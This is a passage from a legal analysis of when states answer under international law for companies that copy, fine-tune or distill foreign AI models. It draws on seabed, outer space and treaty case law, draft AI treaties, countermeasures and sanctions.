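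The Chamber distinguished the duty to ensure from duties that the state must perform itself, such as helping the International Seabed Authority to control mining. A good licensing law is no defense to a breach of these direct obligations. An AI treaty could create a similar direct obligation by requiring H to report every licensed training run on M. If H's regulator forgot to report one, H would be in breach even if it had supervised L perfectly.

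### The liability gap

Under the seabed regime, a sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure is proven to have caused the damage. The company is liable for the harm it does, and the state does not have to pay merely because the company cannot.

This can leave victims unpaid. Suppose L's derivative of M helps criminals shut down hospitals in S, causing $2 billion in losses. L is liable for all of it but has only $200 million. If H took every appropriate measure, it owes nothing, and the hospitals bear the remaining $1.8 billion. The result is the same if H was careless but S cannot show that better supervision would have stopped L.

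Governments disagreed before the ITLOS Chamber over whether the sponsoring state should cover whatever the company could not pay. The Chamber decided that the convention does not allow for such residual liability and that customary law does not impose it. It suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund for uncovered damage. States could create a similar fund for AI by charging each licensed developer a fee, or they could refuse a license to any company without enough insurance.

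The opinion could still help S when nobody has suffered damage. The convention's liability rules require damage, but the Chamber held that a state that fails to meet its obligations without causing damage is still responsible under customary international law. S could therefore ask a tribunal, even before any hospital lost power, to declare H's licensing system inadequate.

### Direct responsibility for private activities

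Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) goes further than Article 139. States "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private entities carry them out, and for "assuring" that those activities comply with the treaty. Private activities also require a state's "authorization and continuing supervision". The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to leave it open to companies.

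Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI is a rule of attribution. Bin Cheng, a leading scholar of space law, thought it was, so that a private company's conduct in space counts as its state's own. On this view, if a company puts a nuclear weapon into orbit, its state has broken the treaty's ban on such weapons, even if the state supervised the company diligently. Others read the article as a primary rule that requires states to ensure that private operators follow the rules, much as Article 139 does.

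The wording of Article VI gives some support to both readings. If states answered only for poor supervision, the first half of its sentence would add nothing to the second. But Article 139 also lists states and private companies side by side, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber found that it does not attribute the companies' conduct to states. Cheng's reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 139 only requires states to ensure compliance, whereas Article VI makes them responsible for the activities themselves.

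Practice has not settled the question. In December 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites in the American company SpaceX's Starlink network, and quoted Article VI as a reminder of American responsibility. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites from India after the US communications regulator had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The company later paid $900,000 to settle with the regulator. On Cheng's view, the launch was attributable to the United States as if a government agency had carried it out. But the satellites hit nothing, and no other state is known to have brought a claim.

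The choice between these readings would decide the case of company L. If L's conduct is attributable to H and the AI treaty forbids its parties to fine-tune M, H is in breach as soon as L starts training. S would not have to prove that a ministry instructed L or that H controlled it. If the clause only requires supervision, H can defend itself by showing how well it supervised L, although yearly visits are hard to describe as "continuing" supervision.

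### Investigation on notice

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism (1999) contains a more modest duty. If a state receives information that an alleged financier of terrorism may be on its territory, Article 9 requires it to take the measures necessary under its own law to investigate.

The International Court of Justice applied this article in *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024). Ukraine had sent Russia diplomatic notes about people and organizations it suspected of raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The Court held that the threshold for the duty to investigate is fairly low. Because investigations are meant to discover facts, the state that gives notice need not already have proof, though wholly unsubstantiated allegations do not trigger the duty. Some of Ukraine's notes were detailed enough to meet this threshold. The Court found that Russia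 had violated Article 9 because it should have investigated and, if it needed more information, told Ukraine what was missing.

That was Ukraine's only success under the convention. The Court rejected Ukraine's other claims, that Russia had failed to freeze funds, prosecute suspects, give legal assistance or cooperate in prevention. It declared the breach and confirmed that Russia still had to investigate properly supported allegations, but ordered no compensation.

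Under a clause like this, S could send H a file naming L and listing the accounts, dates and servers involved. H would have to investigate even if S could not yet prove that L had copied M. This duty is clearer than any H may have under customary international law. But H would satisfy the clause if it investigated honestly, even if it found too little evidence to prosecute. The clause also does nothing about copying that S has not noticed.

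### Liability without fault

The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (1972) takes the opposite approach to Article 9. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable to pay compensation", however careful it was. A state also counts as a launching state if it procures the launch or provides the territory for it, so it can have to pay for damage caused by a private company's rocket. For damage in space, the victim must prove fault.

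The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada spent months collecting radioactive debris and claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million, without admitting liability. The Soviet state owned the satellite, so the case did not test how the convention applies to private operators.

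Liability of this kind does not require a wrongful act. H would pay because it hosted a dangerous activity, so S would get money but no finding that H had done wrong. States have to agree to this liability by treaty. The Seabed Disputes Chamber noted that the International Law Commission's work on harm from lawful activities had not produced a general rule making states liable for such harm.

A state's liability would depend heavily on how the AI treaty defined damage. The 1972 convention covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property. Under that definition, a hospital shutdown might count if patients died. Revenue that M's developer lost to a cheaper rival probably would not, unless the AI treaty expressly included it.

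### One secret training run under five clauses

Suppose H's law makes it a crime to fine-tune M without a license. Inspectors visit each licensed lab once a year. L passes its inspection in January, secretly fine-tunes M on undeclared chips in March, and starts selling the result in May. H learns of this when S complains in June.

| Clause | Does H answer for L's run in March? | What could change the result |
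|---|---|---|
| Prohibit and prevent | Probably not. H has banned the run and made an effort to prevent it | Evidence that H had no means of finding undeclared chips and had not looked for any |
| Responsibility to ensure | Probably not, and H owes nothing for the damage | Proof that yearly inspections were unreasonable; for compensation, also that better ones would have averted the damage |
| Direct responsibility | Yes, if the clause attributes L's conduct to H | A tribunal that reads the clause as a duty to supervise, in which case S must show that yearly visits fell short |
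| Investigation on notice | No. H's duty begins with the complaint in June | A refusal to investigate, which would put H in breach from then on |
| Liability without fault | H must pay for damage but has committed no wrong | A definition of damage that leaves out lost revenue |

These results are predictions based on clauses about other subjects. Only the third and fifth clauses could make H answer for what happened in March even if it had been careful.

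### Which governments would want which clause

A government that considered only its interests as a source state would want a clause imposing direct responsibility, because S would then not have to prove a link between L and H, which is the hardest part of its case. But the states with the most valuable models also have the most developers. If the United States obtained such a clause, it would answer for every American start-up that fine-tuned a controlled Chinese model, and Beijing already complains that American companies distill Chinese models. China's note about Starlink shows how readily a rival would use the clause. Both governments would therefore probably settle for obligations of conduct, perhaps with a duty to investigate.

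A country with few AI companies but many vulnerable hospitals has less to lose from liability without fault, because it would seldom have to pay. A small state that hoped to attract data centers would fear the same clause for the reason Nauru did, and might ask for a lower standard of care than rich states. One argument against agreeing comes from the seabed opinion, in which the Chamber held that the general rules on sponsoring states apply equally to developed and developing countries, partly because companies could otherwise set up in whichever state regulated them least.

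Compensation matters little to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, because no one would be left to receive it. They need a clause that prevents dangerous training, so they tend to borrow from arms control. M's developer, by contrast, mostly wants L's product off the market. A duty to investigate quickly might help it more than a broad promise that S would have to enforce over several years.

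A treaty between H and S could combine these clauses by prohibiting unlicensed copies, requiring an investigation within 30 days of a complaint and setting up a fund for damage that a bankrupt developer cannot cover. H would then have specific duties without having to guarantee L's behavior.

### How a special rule displaces the general ones

Whichever clause the states choose, they must decide how it fits with the general law of state responsibility. Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, a special rule displaces the general rules "where and to the extent that" it governs the same question, such as whether a state has committed a wrong or what it then owes. Lawyers call this principle *lex specialis*. States can use a special rule to make H answer for more or less than it would under the general law.

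The International Court of Justice examined the principle in its 2025 climate opinion (paragraphs 410 to 420 of the UN text). It said that a special rule prevails only if it actually conflicts with the general one, or if the states showed a "discernible intention" to exclude the general rule. That intention has to appear in the treaty itself. The Court therefore rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties set up their own system for dealing with breaches, which excluded the general rules.

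The Court looked in three provisions for a sign that the climate treaties replace the general rules. Article 8 of the Paris Agreement sets up cooperation on loss and damage from climate change but does not address liability or compensation. Article 15 creates a compliance committee, which is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot settle disputes or order remedies. The third provision lets states take disputes to the Court or to arbitration but does not require judges to apply special rules. Several states had also declared, when they joined the climate treaties, that the general rules would continue to apply, and the Court concluded that they did.

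By the same reasoning, an AI treaty that only set up a committee to discuss compliance would leave the general rules in place. If H's ministry ordered L to fine-tune M, S could still attribute the training to H under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, even if the treaty mentioned only a duty to supervise. H could avoid this only with an express provision, such as one making the treaty's remedies exclusive for breaches of its licensing rules.

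The seabed convention's liability rules are a real special rule, but a limited one, since custom still covers failures that cause no damage.

A direct-responsibility clause must also be clear. If the AI treaty copied the words of the Outer Space Treaty, H would argue that an ambiguous sentence cannot displace the settled rule that private conduct is not an act of the state. A plainer clause would avoid this problem: "The conduct of a developer licensed by a party shall be considered an act of that party." It would still not cover developers that never applied for a license, who may be the most likely to copy M.

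*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies a related idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It suggests that states could settle by treaty whether they are responsible for what their agents do, though it presents an evolving interpretation of the existing ILC Articles as the better route. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and sets private actors aside, so it does not solve the problem of company L.

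### The Council of Europe's convention

Only one existing AI instrument is a binding treaty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, and states outside Europe can join the convention.

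The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union was the one party to ratify, on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

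Even if the convention were in force, it would require H to do little about L. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. According to the European Commission (2025), parties may either apply the convention's obligations to the private sector or take other appropriate measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

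The convention's exclusions would also help H. It does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. If L fine-tuned M in March and released the result in May, the convention would probably cover the release but not the training.

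The convention comes closest to covering derivatives in Article 16, which calls for testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and when someone has "significantly modified" it. A fine-tuned copy of M could count as significantly modified, while a model distilled from M would be a new system, so the duty would apply before its first use. But the testing is for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. L could pass every test with a model made from stolen weights, because the convention protects people affected by AI systems, not the systems' developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* also finds that the convention creates no obligations specifically for general-purpose models.

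### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Researchers have drafted stricter treaties, though no government has adopted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes stopping dangerous AI development worldwide and draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can build it safely.

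Article I of the MIRI draft requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it does not refer to "necessary measures", so S could argue that it obliges each party to achieve that result. Article IV is milder because each party bans training above certain limits and agrees "to not permit" it, and a state that L has deceived has not permitted the training. If H discovers a forbidden run, it must report and halt it.

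Article II could make H's position worse, because it presumes that unauthorized development that violates the limits is aimed at superintelligence. If L secretly carried out a run above a limit, S could cite this presumption together with Article I to argue that H had failed to prevent superintelligence development, even if L had only wanted a better coding assistant. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating whether a diligent party is in breach.

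The limits are 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations for training a new model and 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Only runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would see all the training code and data. The draft's definition of a training run expressly includes fine-tuning. It does not name distillation, but it covers any process that optimizes a model's weights, so it includes training a student model on M's answers.

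In practice, many derivatives would be too small for the draft to catch. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers trained a model with 72 billion weights on 10,750 examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them took about

6 × 72 billion × 10,750 × 5,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations,

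which is less than one four-hundredth of the level that requires approval. A company could train a model of that size on more than 20 billion tokens of M's answers before it had to tell anyone. The work that M does to produce the answers does not count, because running a model is not training it.

The hardware rules leave similar room. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could stay outside the monitored facilities. They chose the threshold partly because models trained with so little computing have appeared harmless. But those models were trained from scratch, whereas L would start from M's finished weights and keep most of M's abilities. The draft's purpose explains the choice. It is meant to stop AI from advancing beyond its present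 level, and a copy of an existing model does not advance it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computing power would not stop progress altogether, because better data and algorithms would still improve models. Distillation is one way to get better data. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by restricting research and limiting larger runs to approved techniques. The coalition could leave distillation off the approved list, but that would affect only runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

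Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that the parties could not shut down one another's data centers and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, S would benefit most from clauses whose breach is easy to show. A missed report or a refusal to investigate would damage H's reputation more reliably than a long argument about whether its inspections were reasonable.

### What counts as a derivative

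None of these clauses helps S if the treaty's definitions leave out what L did. In *Ukraine v. Russia*, the Court held that "funds" meant money and other assets that people provide for their financial value, and did not include weapons or training. Much of Ukraine's case was about weapons, including the missile system that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, so that part failed. A treaty that forbade "copies of M's weights" would probably exclude distillation in the same way, because a student model has weights of its own.

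Drafters could define a derivative by its origin. This is easy for fine-tuned models, which begin as copies of their parent's weights. For distillation, the definition needs a limit, because the internet now contains so much AI-written text that a developer collecting web pages will pick up some of M's answers unintentionally. If any trace of M in the training data counted, nearly every new model would be a derivative of M. A workable definition might cover a model whose developer deliberately collected M's answers and trained on more than a set number of tokens from them. S would then have to prove both intent and quantity, which would be easier if the treaty required developers to keep records of their training data.

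A treaty could instead define controlled models by what they can do. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so nobody has to trace a toxin to the laboratory that first made it. A treaty could likewise control any model that can find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. It would cover L's model whether L had fine-tuned M, distilled it or built its own model from scratch, and S would need test results instead of evidence about L's data. But this definition would also cover M, and would not protect M's developer against a harmless copy that took its customers.

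## Claims when the copying crosses several states or several generations of models

A company can copy a foreign model without doing much of the work in its home state. Suppose company L's managers and engineers are in home state H, but L buys access to model M through resellers in state R and trains its derivative in a rented data center in state T. L then publishes the derivative's weights. A year later, criminals use a modified version to attack hospitals in source state S.

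According to Just Security, Chinese AI companies have rented American computing power through cloud companies in third countries and physically carried training data to chip clusters in Southeast Asia.

### Which state can act at each step

A state has authority over its territory and its nationals, including companies registered under its law, and its duty to stop harmful private conduct extends only as far as that authority. Several states can therefore each have a duty to deal with the part of L's work that is under their authority.

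| Step | State best placed to act | What it could do | What it would find hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | R | Shut down resellers that use false identities | What L does with M's answers |
| Training | T | Order the data center to suspend L's account | Whether L's training data contains M's answers |
| Releasing the weights | H | Order L's managers to hold them back | How strangers will modify the model |

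R bears the least responsibility. Reselling a subscription may break the developer's terms, but it does not violate a right of S, so customary law probably does not require R to stop it. R would also have trouble identifying the resellers that serve distillers, because those resellers mix distillation with ordinary traffic. In WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares separating the two to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

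T's position is somewhat like Albania's in *Corfu Channel*, because the activity is on its territory. But the data center's operator can see how many chips L is using but not what is in the training data, so T will rarely know enough to act until S notifies it. After that, T can act faster than anyone else, since suspending one account stops the training run. If L is making a dangerous model and T ignores a detailed warning, S has a reasonable claim against T as well as against H.

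Sometimes S has as much power over the chips as T does. If a cloud company from S owns the data center, S can order that company to cut off L's access, wherever the data center is.

L could also register in a state where it has only a mailbox. That state could fine L or strike it off the register, but it would have no one to question and little reason to know what L was training. Because L's managers are in H, most of the duty would fall on H under the test of capacity to influence. Under the seabed convention, if one party's nationals control a mining company registered in another, both states must sponsor it. An AI treaty could similarly require L to have a license from both H and the state where it is registered.

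L benefits most from moving the training abroad if T has not joined the AI treaty, because T then owes S nothing under it. H is still a party, but its duty extends only as far as the treaty covers what H's companies do abroad. S would therefore want the treaty to cover the managers who order a training run as well as the chips that perform it.

### Aid to another state and aid to a company

S might accuse T of complicity. Article 16 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible if it "aids or assists another State" in committing a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act would also have to be wrongful if the helper committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrong and must contribute significantly to it.

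Suppose H, S and T have all joined a treaty that forbids unauthorized fine-tuning of M. H's ministry orders L to fine-tune the stolen weights, and T's government lends its national supercomputer for the training, knowing what H is doing. L's training counts as H's act, so H has broken the treaty, and T is responsible for helping. T would not be responsible if it had never joined the treaty, since it would then have been free to fine-tune M itself. It would also not be responsible if it had rented out the machine without knowing what H wanted it for, because a state that gives aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

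Even when Article 16 applies, T is responsible only for its own help. If H could easily have used other chips and would have done so, T does not have to compensate S for the whole training run.

Without the ministry's order, the claim fails even if T knew everything about L's plans, because L's training is then not H's act and H has committed no wrong that T could assist. S would have to rely on T's own duty to prevent harm.

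Lawyers have debated a similar gap in relation to armed groups. Moynihan (2016), which also advises governments on helping armed groups, presents Article 16 as a rule about one state's aid to another. An analysis in Just Security, written with the fight against ISIL in mind, discusses whether the rule extends to such groups and warns governments of the legal risk. But extending it to them would not help S much with L. Parts of the law of war bind organized armed groups directly, so they can violate international law themselves, while L has usually broken only a contract or a national law.

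### One loss, several responsible states

If H and T both ignore warnings about L's dangerous derivative, each has broken its own duty. T cannot reduce its responsibility by pointing out that H did nothing either. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but the Court awarded Britain its full claim against Albania because Albania had failed to warn the ships.

Article 47 covers the narrower case in which several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, such as when H and T jointly run the laboratory that copies M. S may then hold each state responsible but cannot recover more than it lost. Whichever state pays may be able to seek a contribution from the other.

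The International Court of Justice considered a much larger group of possible wrongdoers in its climate opinion. Almost every country has emitted greenhouse gases, and some governments doubted that the ordinary rules could work with so many contributors. The Court held in paragraphs 430 and 431 that they could, and that an injured state may hold each responsible state to account separately. By analogy, S could bring separate claims against H, R and T, but it would still have to prove a separate breach by each state it chose.

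### When other developers build on the derivative

Once L publishes its weights, other companies can use them to make their own models. In a real case, Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on an open model from Moonshot, as WYSU reported in April 2026. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of extracting Claude's abilities, and the US security agencies repeated the accusation in September.

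If the Moonshot model that Anysphere chose had been trained on Claude's answers, the chain of copying would have run from an American company to a Chinese one and then to another American one. It could not have included the alleged distillation of Fable 5 for Kimi K3, which came later.

Under international law, responsibility depends on conduct, not on a model's ancestry. If it followed the model from one developer to the next, the United States would have to answer for Anysphere's product and would also be the state with the best claim. Anysphere used a model that Moonshot had offered to the public, and it did not need to deceive Anthropic or evade any block. Whatever Moonshot may have done earlier therefore does not give the US government a duty to stop Anysphere.

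Article 41 is the general rule that comes closest to passing responsibility for a wrong from one state to another. It forbids states to recognize a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, which is one of the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide and aggression. Copying an AI model does not fall in that category.

A treaty could go further by defining a derivative to include models made from other derivatives. Each new training run would then raise the question of whether the state where it took place was responsible. To limit how far this extends, the treaty might cover a developer only if it knew, or should have known, that an earlier model was an unauthorized copy. After an official warning like the September advisory, a company that built on a model it named would find it hard to plead ignorance.

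### Whether open release is a continuing breach

Suppose a treaty forbids states to publish M's derivatives, and H's ministry uploads one. Under Article 14, an act that does not continue breaches an obligation when the state performs it, "even if its effects continue". The upload is such an act, and the copies that strangers make from one another's files a year later are its effects. But if the ministry keeps the file on its own website and sends it to anyone who asks, its conduct is continuing, and Article 30 requires H to stop by taking the file down.

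If L uploads the file on its own initiative, S would complain that H failed to prevent the release. A breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues, but only if the duty covers its continuation. The Commission gives the example of *Trail Smelter*, where the breach lasted as long as the fumes did. It contrasts this with a duty to prevent the publication of certain information, because publication may defeat the whole purpose of the duty.

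Model weights are information, so H's failure to prevent their release is probably complete on the day L publishes them. S has a better argument for a continuing breach if the treaty requires H to prevent the availability of dangerous models, because H could still order L to remove the weights and ask hosting companies to do the same.

The difference affects what S can demand. If the breach is over, S cannot ask H to end it, although it can ask for reparation and perhaps for a guarantee that H will inspect future models before release. If H joined the treaty after the release, S has a claim only if the treaty also prohibits leaving the model available. If L publishes an improved version in September, H's failure to prevent that release is a new breach.

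S also needs to know when the breach begins. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Czechoslovakia had spent almost a year building works to divert the Danube. The International Court of Justice held that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river in October 1992, because it could have abandoned the project until then. If a treaty prohibits only release, L's training is likewise only preparation for a breach. S can warn H during the training and ask it to act, but S cannot yet claim that a forbidden release has occurred.

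### Harm several steps removed from the copying

H is responsible only for the injury that its breach caused. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court looked for a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Tribunals have also asked whether the injury was foreseeable and whether it was the kind of harm the broken rule was meant to prevent.

The purpose of the rule that H broke could determine whether the claim about the hospitals succeeds. If H failed in a duty to control dangerous models, an attack on a hospital is the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent. H could not easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable, either. Just Security reports research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safeguards, and warns that openly released copies could help people conduct cyber operations. If instead H broke TRIPS by leaving the developer without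 a remedy for stolen trade secrets, the developer's lost sales are within the rule's purpose, but the damage to the hospitals probably is not.

The causal link weakens as more people work on the model. A developer in another state might adapt L's model for medical research, a hobbyist might combine the result with two other models, and criminals might then train that version on their own collection of hacking tools. If the hacking ability came mainly from the criminals' data, H's failure to stop L is a remote cause at most. But if L's original model could already break into the same hospital software and nobody improved that ability, the number of later versions matters much less. S could support its claim by running the same hacking tests on each version. No court has set a limit on the number of generations.

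In the climate opinion, the Court accepted that the link between one state's emissions and a particular harm is more tenuous than for local pollution, but it did not treat proof as impossible. That helps S argue that a long causal chain does not automatically defeat its claim, though S must still prove each link.

When several causes produce the same loss, tribunals do not normally reduce compensation unless they can separate out part of the loss. In the *Zafiro* case, Filipino insurgents and the crew of a ship for which the United States was responsible had both caused some of the damage. The tribunal could not separate their shares, so it held the United States liable for all of the damage but refused to add interest.

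H would try to make such a separation for the developer's lost sales by arguing that customers chose L's product because of L's own engineering. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency primarily to a change in reinforcement learning, not to copying American competitors. Outsiders can rarely measure how much a model gained from distillation. That uncertainty could count against H if the tribunal followed *Zafiro*, but tribunals are also reluctant to award speculative profits. The developer's best evidence would be that particular customers canceled long-term contracts to buy L's model.

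### Carelessness in guarding the weights

Suppose M's developer left the weights on a server with a default password, and H's intelligence service stole them. The developer's carelessness does not make the theft lawful, so H cannot use it as a defense. But Article 39 requires a tribunal to take negligence into account when it decides on reparation, so S might recover less for the developer's losses.

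The article covers negligence by the injured state and by any "person or entity in relation to whom reparation is sought". If S claims for damage to its hospitals, it is not seeking reparation for the developer, so the developer's weak password should not by itself reduce the compensation for the hospitals. H would have to show that the hospitals had neglected their own security or that S itself had been careless, for example because its regulator had inspected the server and ignored the problem.

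A victim is also expected to limit its losses once it discovers the harm. A developer that sees L collecting M's answers and does nothing for six months may be unable to recover losses it could have avoided. But its attempts to stop the collection do not have to succeed. According to Just Security, Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts and others replaced them within hours. The bans would help show that Anthropic had acted reasonably, even though the collection continued.

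S should not delay its own claim either. In *LaGrand* (2001), a case about two German citizens whom Arizona had executed, the International Court of Justice criticized Germany for waiting so long to sue. The Court said it would have taken the delay into account if Germany had asked for compensation.

### Which states may claim

Under Article 42, S can claim as an injured state if H owed the obligation to S individually. That covers a break-in that violated S's sovereignty and a breach of a treaty between only H and S. If H owed the obligation to a group of states, S must usually show that the breach specially affected it. If the criminals attack hospitals in another country, that country has the best claim under a treaty on dangerous models, even if S built M.

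Some treaties work only if every party complies. The Commission cites disarmament as an example, because each state gives up weapons on the understanding that the others will too. A serious breach of such a treaty radically changes the position of all the parties, so each of them counts as injured. A treaty that stopped the training of very powerful models could work the same way. One small fine-tuning run probably would not be serious enough to have this effect, but a secret run far above the treaty's limit might be.

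Other parties may still have a right to complain under Article 48 if the treaty protects a collective interest. They can demand that H end the breach, and they can seek reparation for the victims but not for themselves.

The losses an injured state can recover depend on how the tribunal classifies the respondent state's conduct. If a company distilled a controlled model on the instructions of one of the respondent's ministries, and a treaty prohibited this, the respondent owes reparation for the distillation. If the respondent only failed to supervise the company, the injured state can recover the losses that proper supervision would have prevented.

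### The developer's lawsuit and the need for a court

When S claims for its developer's losses, Article 44 adds conditions. The developer must have S's nationality, which for a company usually means registration there. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), Belgium could not claim for a Canadian company even though most of its shareholders were said to be Belgian. If an American group kept the rights to M in an Irish company, Ireland might therefore be the state entitled to claim for that company's losses.

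The developer must also first use any effective remedies in H, such as a lawsuit against L, but it need not bring a case that is bound to fail. A tribunal would look at the substance of the claim, even if S tried to avoid this requirement by complaining of an injury to itself, such as a break-in to servers on its territory. In *ELSI*, the United States argued that part of its case was about its own treaty rights, but the Court still applied the local-remedies rule because the case was mainly about harm to American companies.

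The Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection do not require a victim to exhaust local remedies if it had no relevant connection with the state it complains about, an exception that could matter for distillation. The farmers in *Trail Smelter* had never chosen to do business in Canada, and nobody insisted that they sue there first. A developer that refused to sell in H could make the same argument, but one with an office and thousands of customers in H would probably have to sue there first.

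Even a strong claim needs a court with jurisdiction, and no general international court can hear a case against a state without its consent. China has not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and the United States announced in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case, that it was withdrawing its acceptance. The two states could agree to submit the distillation dispute to the Court, or rely on a treaty that already gives it jurisdiction, but neither looks likely. The WTO needs no separate consent because members accept its dispute procedure when they join, but the losing side can still block a final result by appealing.

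When several states are involved, the Court may also be unable to decide a claim against only one of them. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia over a treaty Australia had made with Indonesia. The Court declined to decide the case because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia, which was not a party, had acted lawfully. S would face the same problem if it sued T alone for helping H break a treaty.

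S would do better to sue T for T's own failure to act on a warning. Nauru took a similar approach when it sued Australia over damage from phosphate mining. Australia had administered the island together with Britain and New Zealand, but in 1992 the Court allowed the case to proceed against Australia alone. Australia later agreed to pay an amount equal to the full claim, and the other two governments contributed.

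### Countermeasures against H

If no court is available, S may consider countermeasures. Suppose H has broken a treaty by stealing M's weights and refuses to pay. Until H complies, S could suspend landing rights it had promised H's airlines in an aviation agreement.

S must first call on H to meet its obligations, notify H that it has decided to take the measure, and offer to negotiate, although S can act sooner if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, and S must lift it once H has complied. The measure cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and S must continue to respect H's embassies. If it turns out that H did nothing wrong, S will have broken the aviation agreement.

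The same conditions would apply if S's military broke into L's servers and deleted the derivative, assuming the operation violated H's sovereignty. If L alone had done wrong, S could not justify the operation as a countermeasure, because countermeasures are available only against a responsible state. S should also keep a copy of the deleted files if it can, since countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible. If the servers were in T, S would need a separate justification toward T.

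Trade treaties can narrow S's options further. A WTO member needs the organization's authorization before it suspends trade concessions in response to another member's breach. Even if S concluded that H had violated TRIPS, it would need that authorization before responding with a tariff above its agreed limit.

### Sanctions on companies

The measures Americans proposed against Chinese AI companies in 2026 do not depend on a finding that China broke international law. Just Security recommends three phases. First, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and, by default, refuse licenses to export to them. Second, the president would issue an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows economic restrictions during a declared national emergency. The order could stop American cloud companies from supplying the three with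 computing power for training, and could freeze the assets of individual executives and proxy operators. Third, if the three companies continued, the United States would impose full blocking sanctions on them and could extend penalties to foreign cloud companies that served them.

To add a company to the Entity List, US officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign-policy interests. In January 2025 they added Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, for helping to modernize China's military, and they did not have to attribute its work to the Chinese state.

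Congress was considering a similar approach. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and sanction foreigners who extract "key technical features" of closed American models. Fedasiuk would sanction industrial-scale fraud but not ordinary distillation. Such sanctions would be easier to defend legally because the United States could point to deceptive conduct without claiming that a technique used throughout the industry is unlawful.

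In general, a state may refuse to trade with a foreign company. Such a refusal is a form of retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response that requires no earlier wrong by the other side. However, the GATT generally prohibits export restrictions between WTO members. The United States would rely on the GATT's security exception, as it did after China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. It argued then that the WTO could not review decisions about national security.

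The proposed penalties on foreign cloud companies are harder to defend. If the United States has promised T in a trade agreement to let T's companies do business in the United States, the penalties might break that promise. The United States could not excuse the breach as a countermeasure against China, because T is a different state. It would have to rely on a security exception or show that T had committed a wrong of its own. Other governments have long objected to American sanctions like these, and since 1996 the European Union has had a law that forbids its companies to comply with some of them.

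China would face the same legal limits if it retaliated. Just Security describes new Chinese controls on exports of critical minerals as a serious risk. China could defend them on security grounds, but it could justify them as countermeasures only by showing that the United States had first broken an obligation to China.
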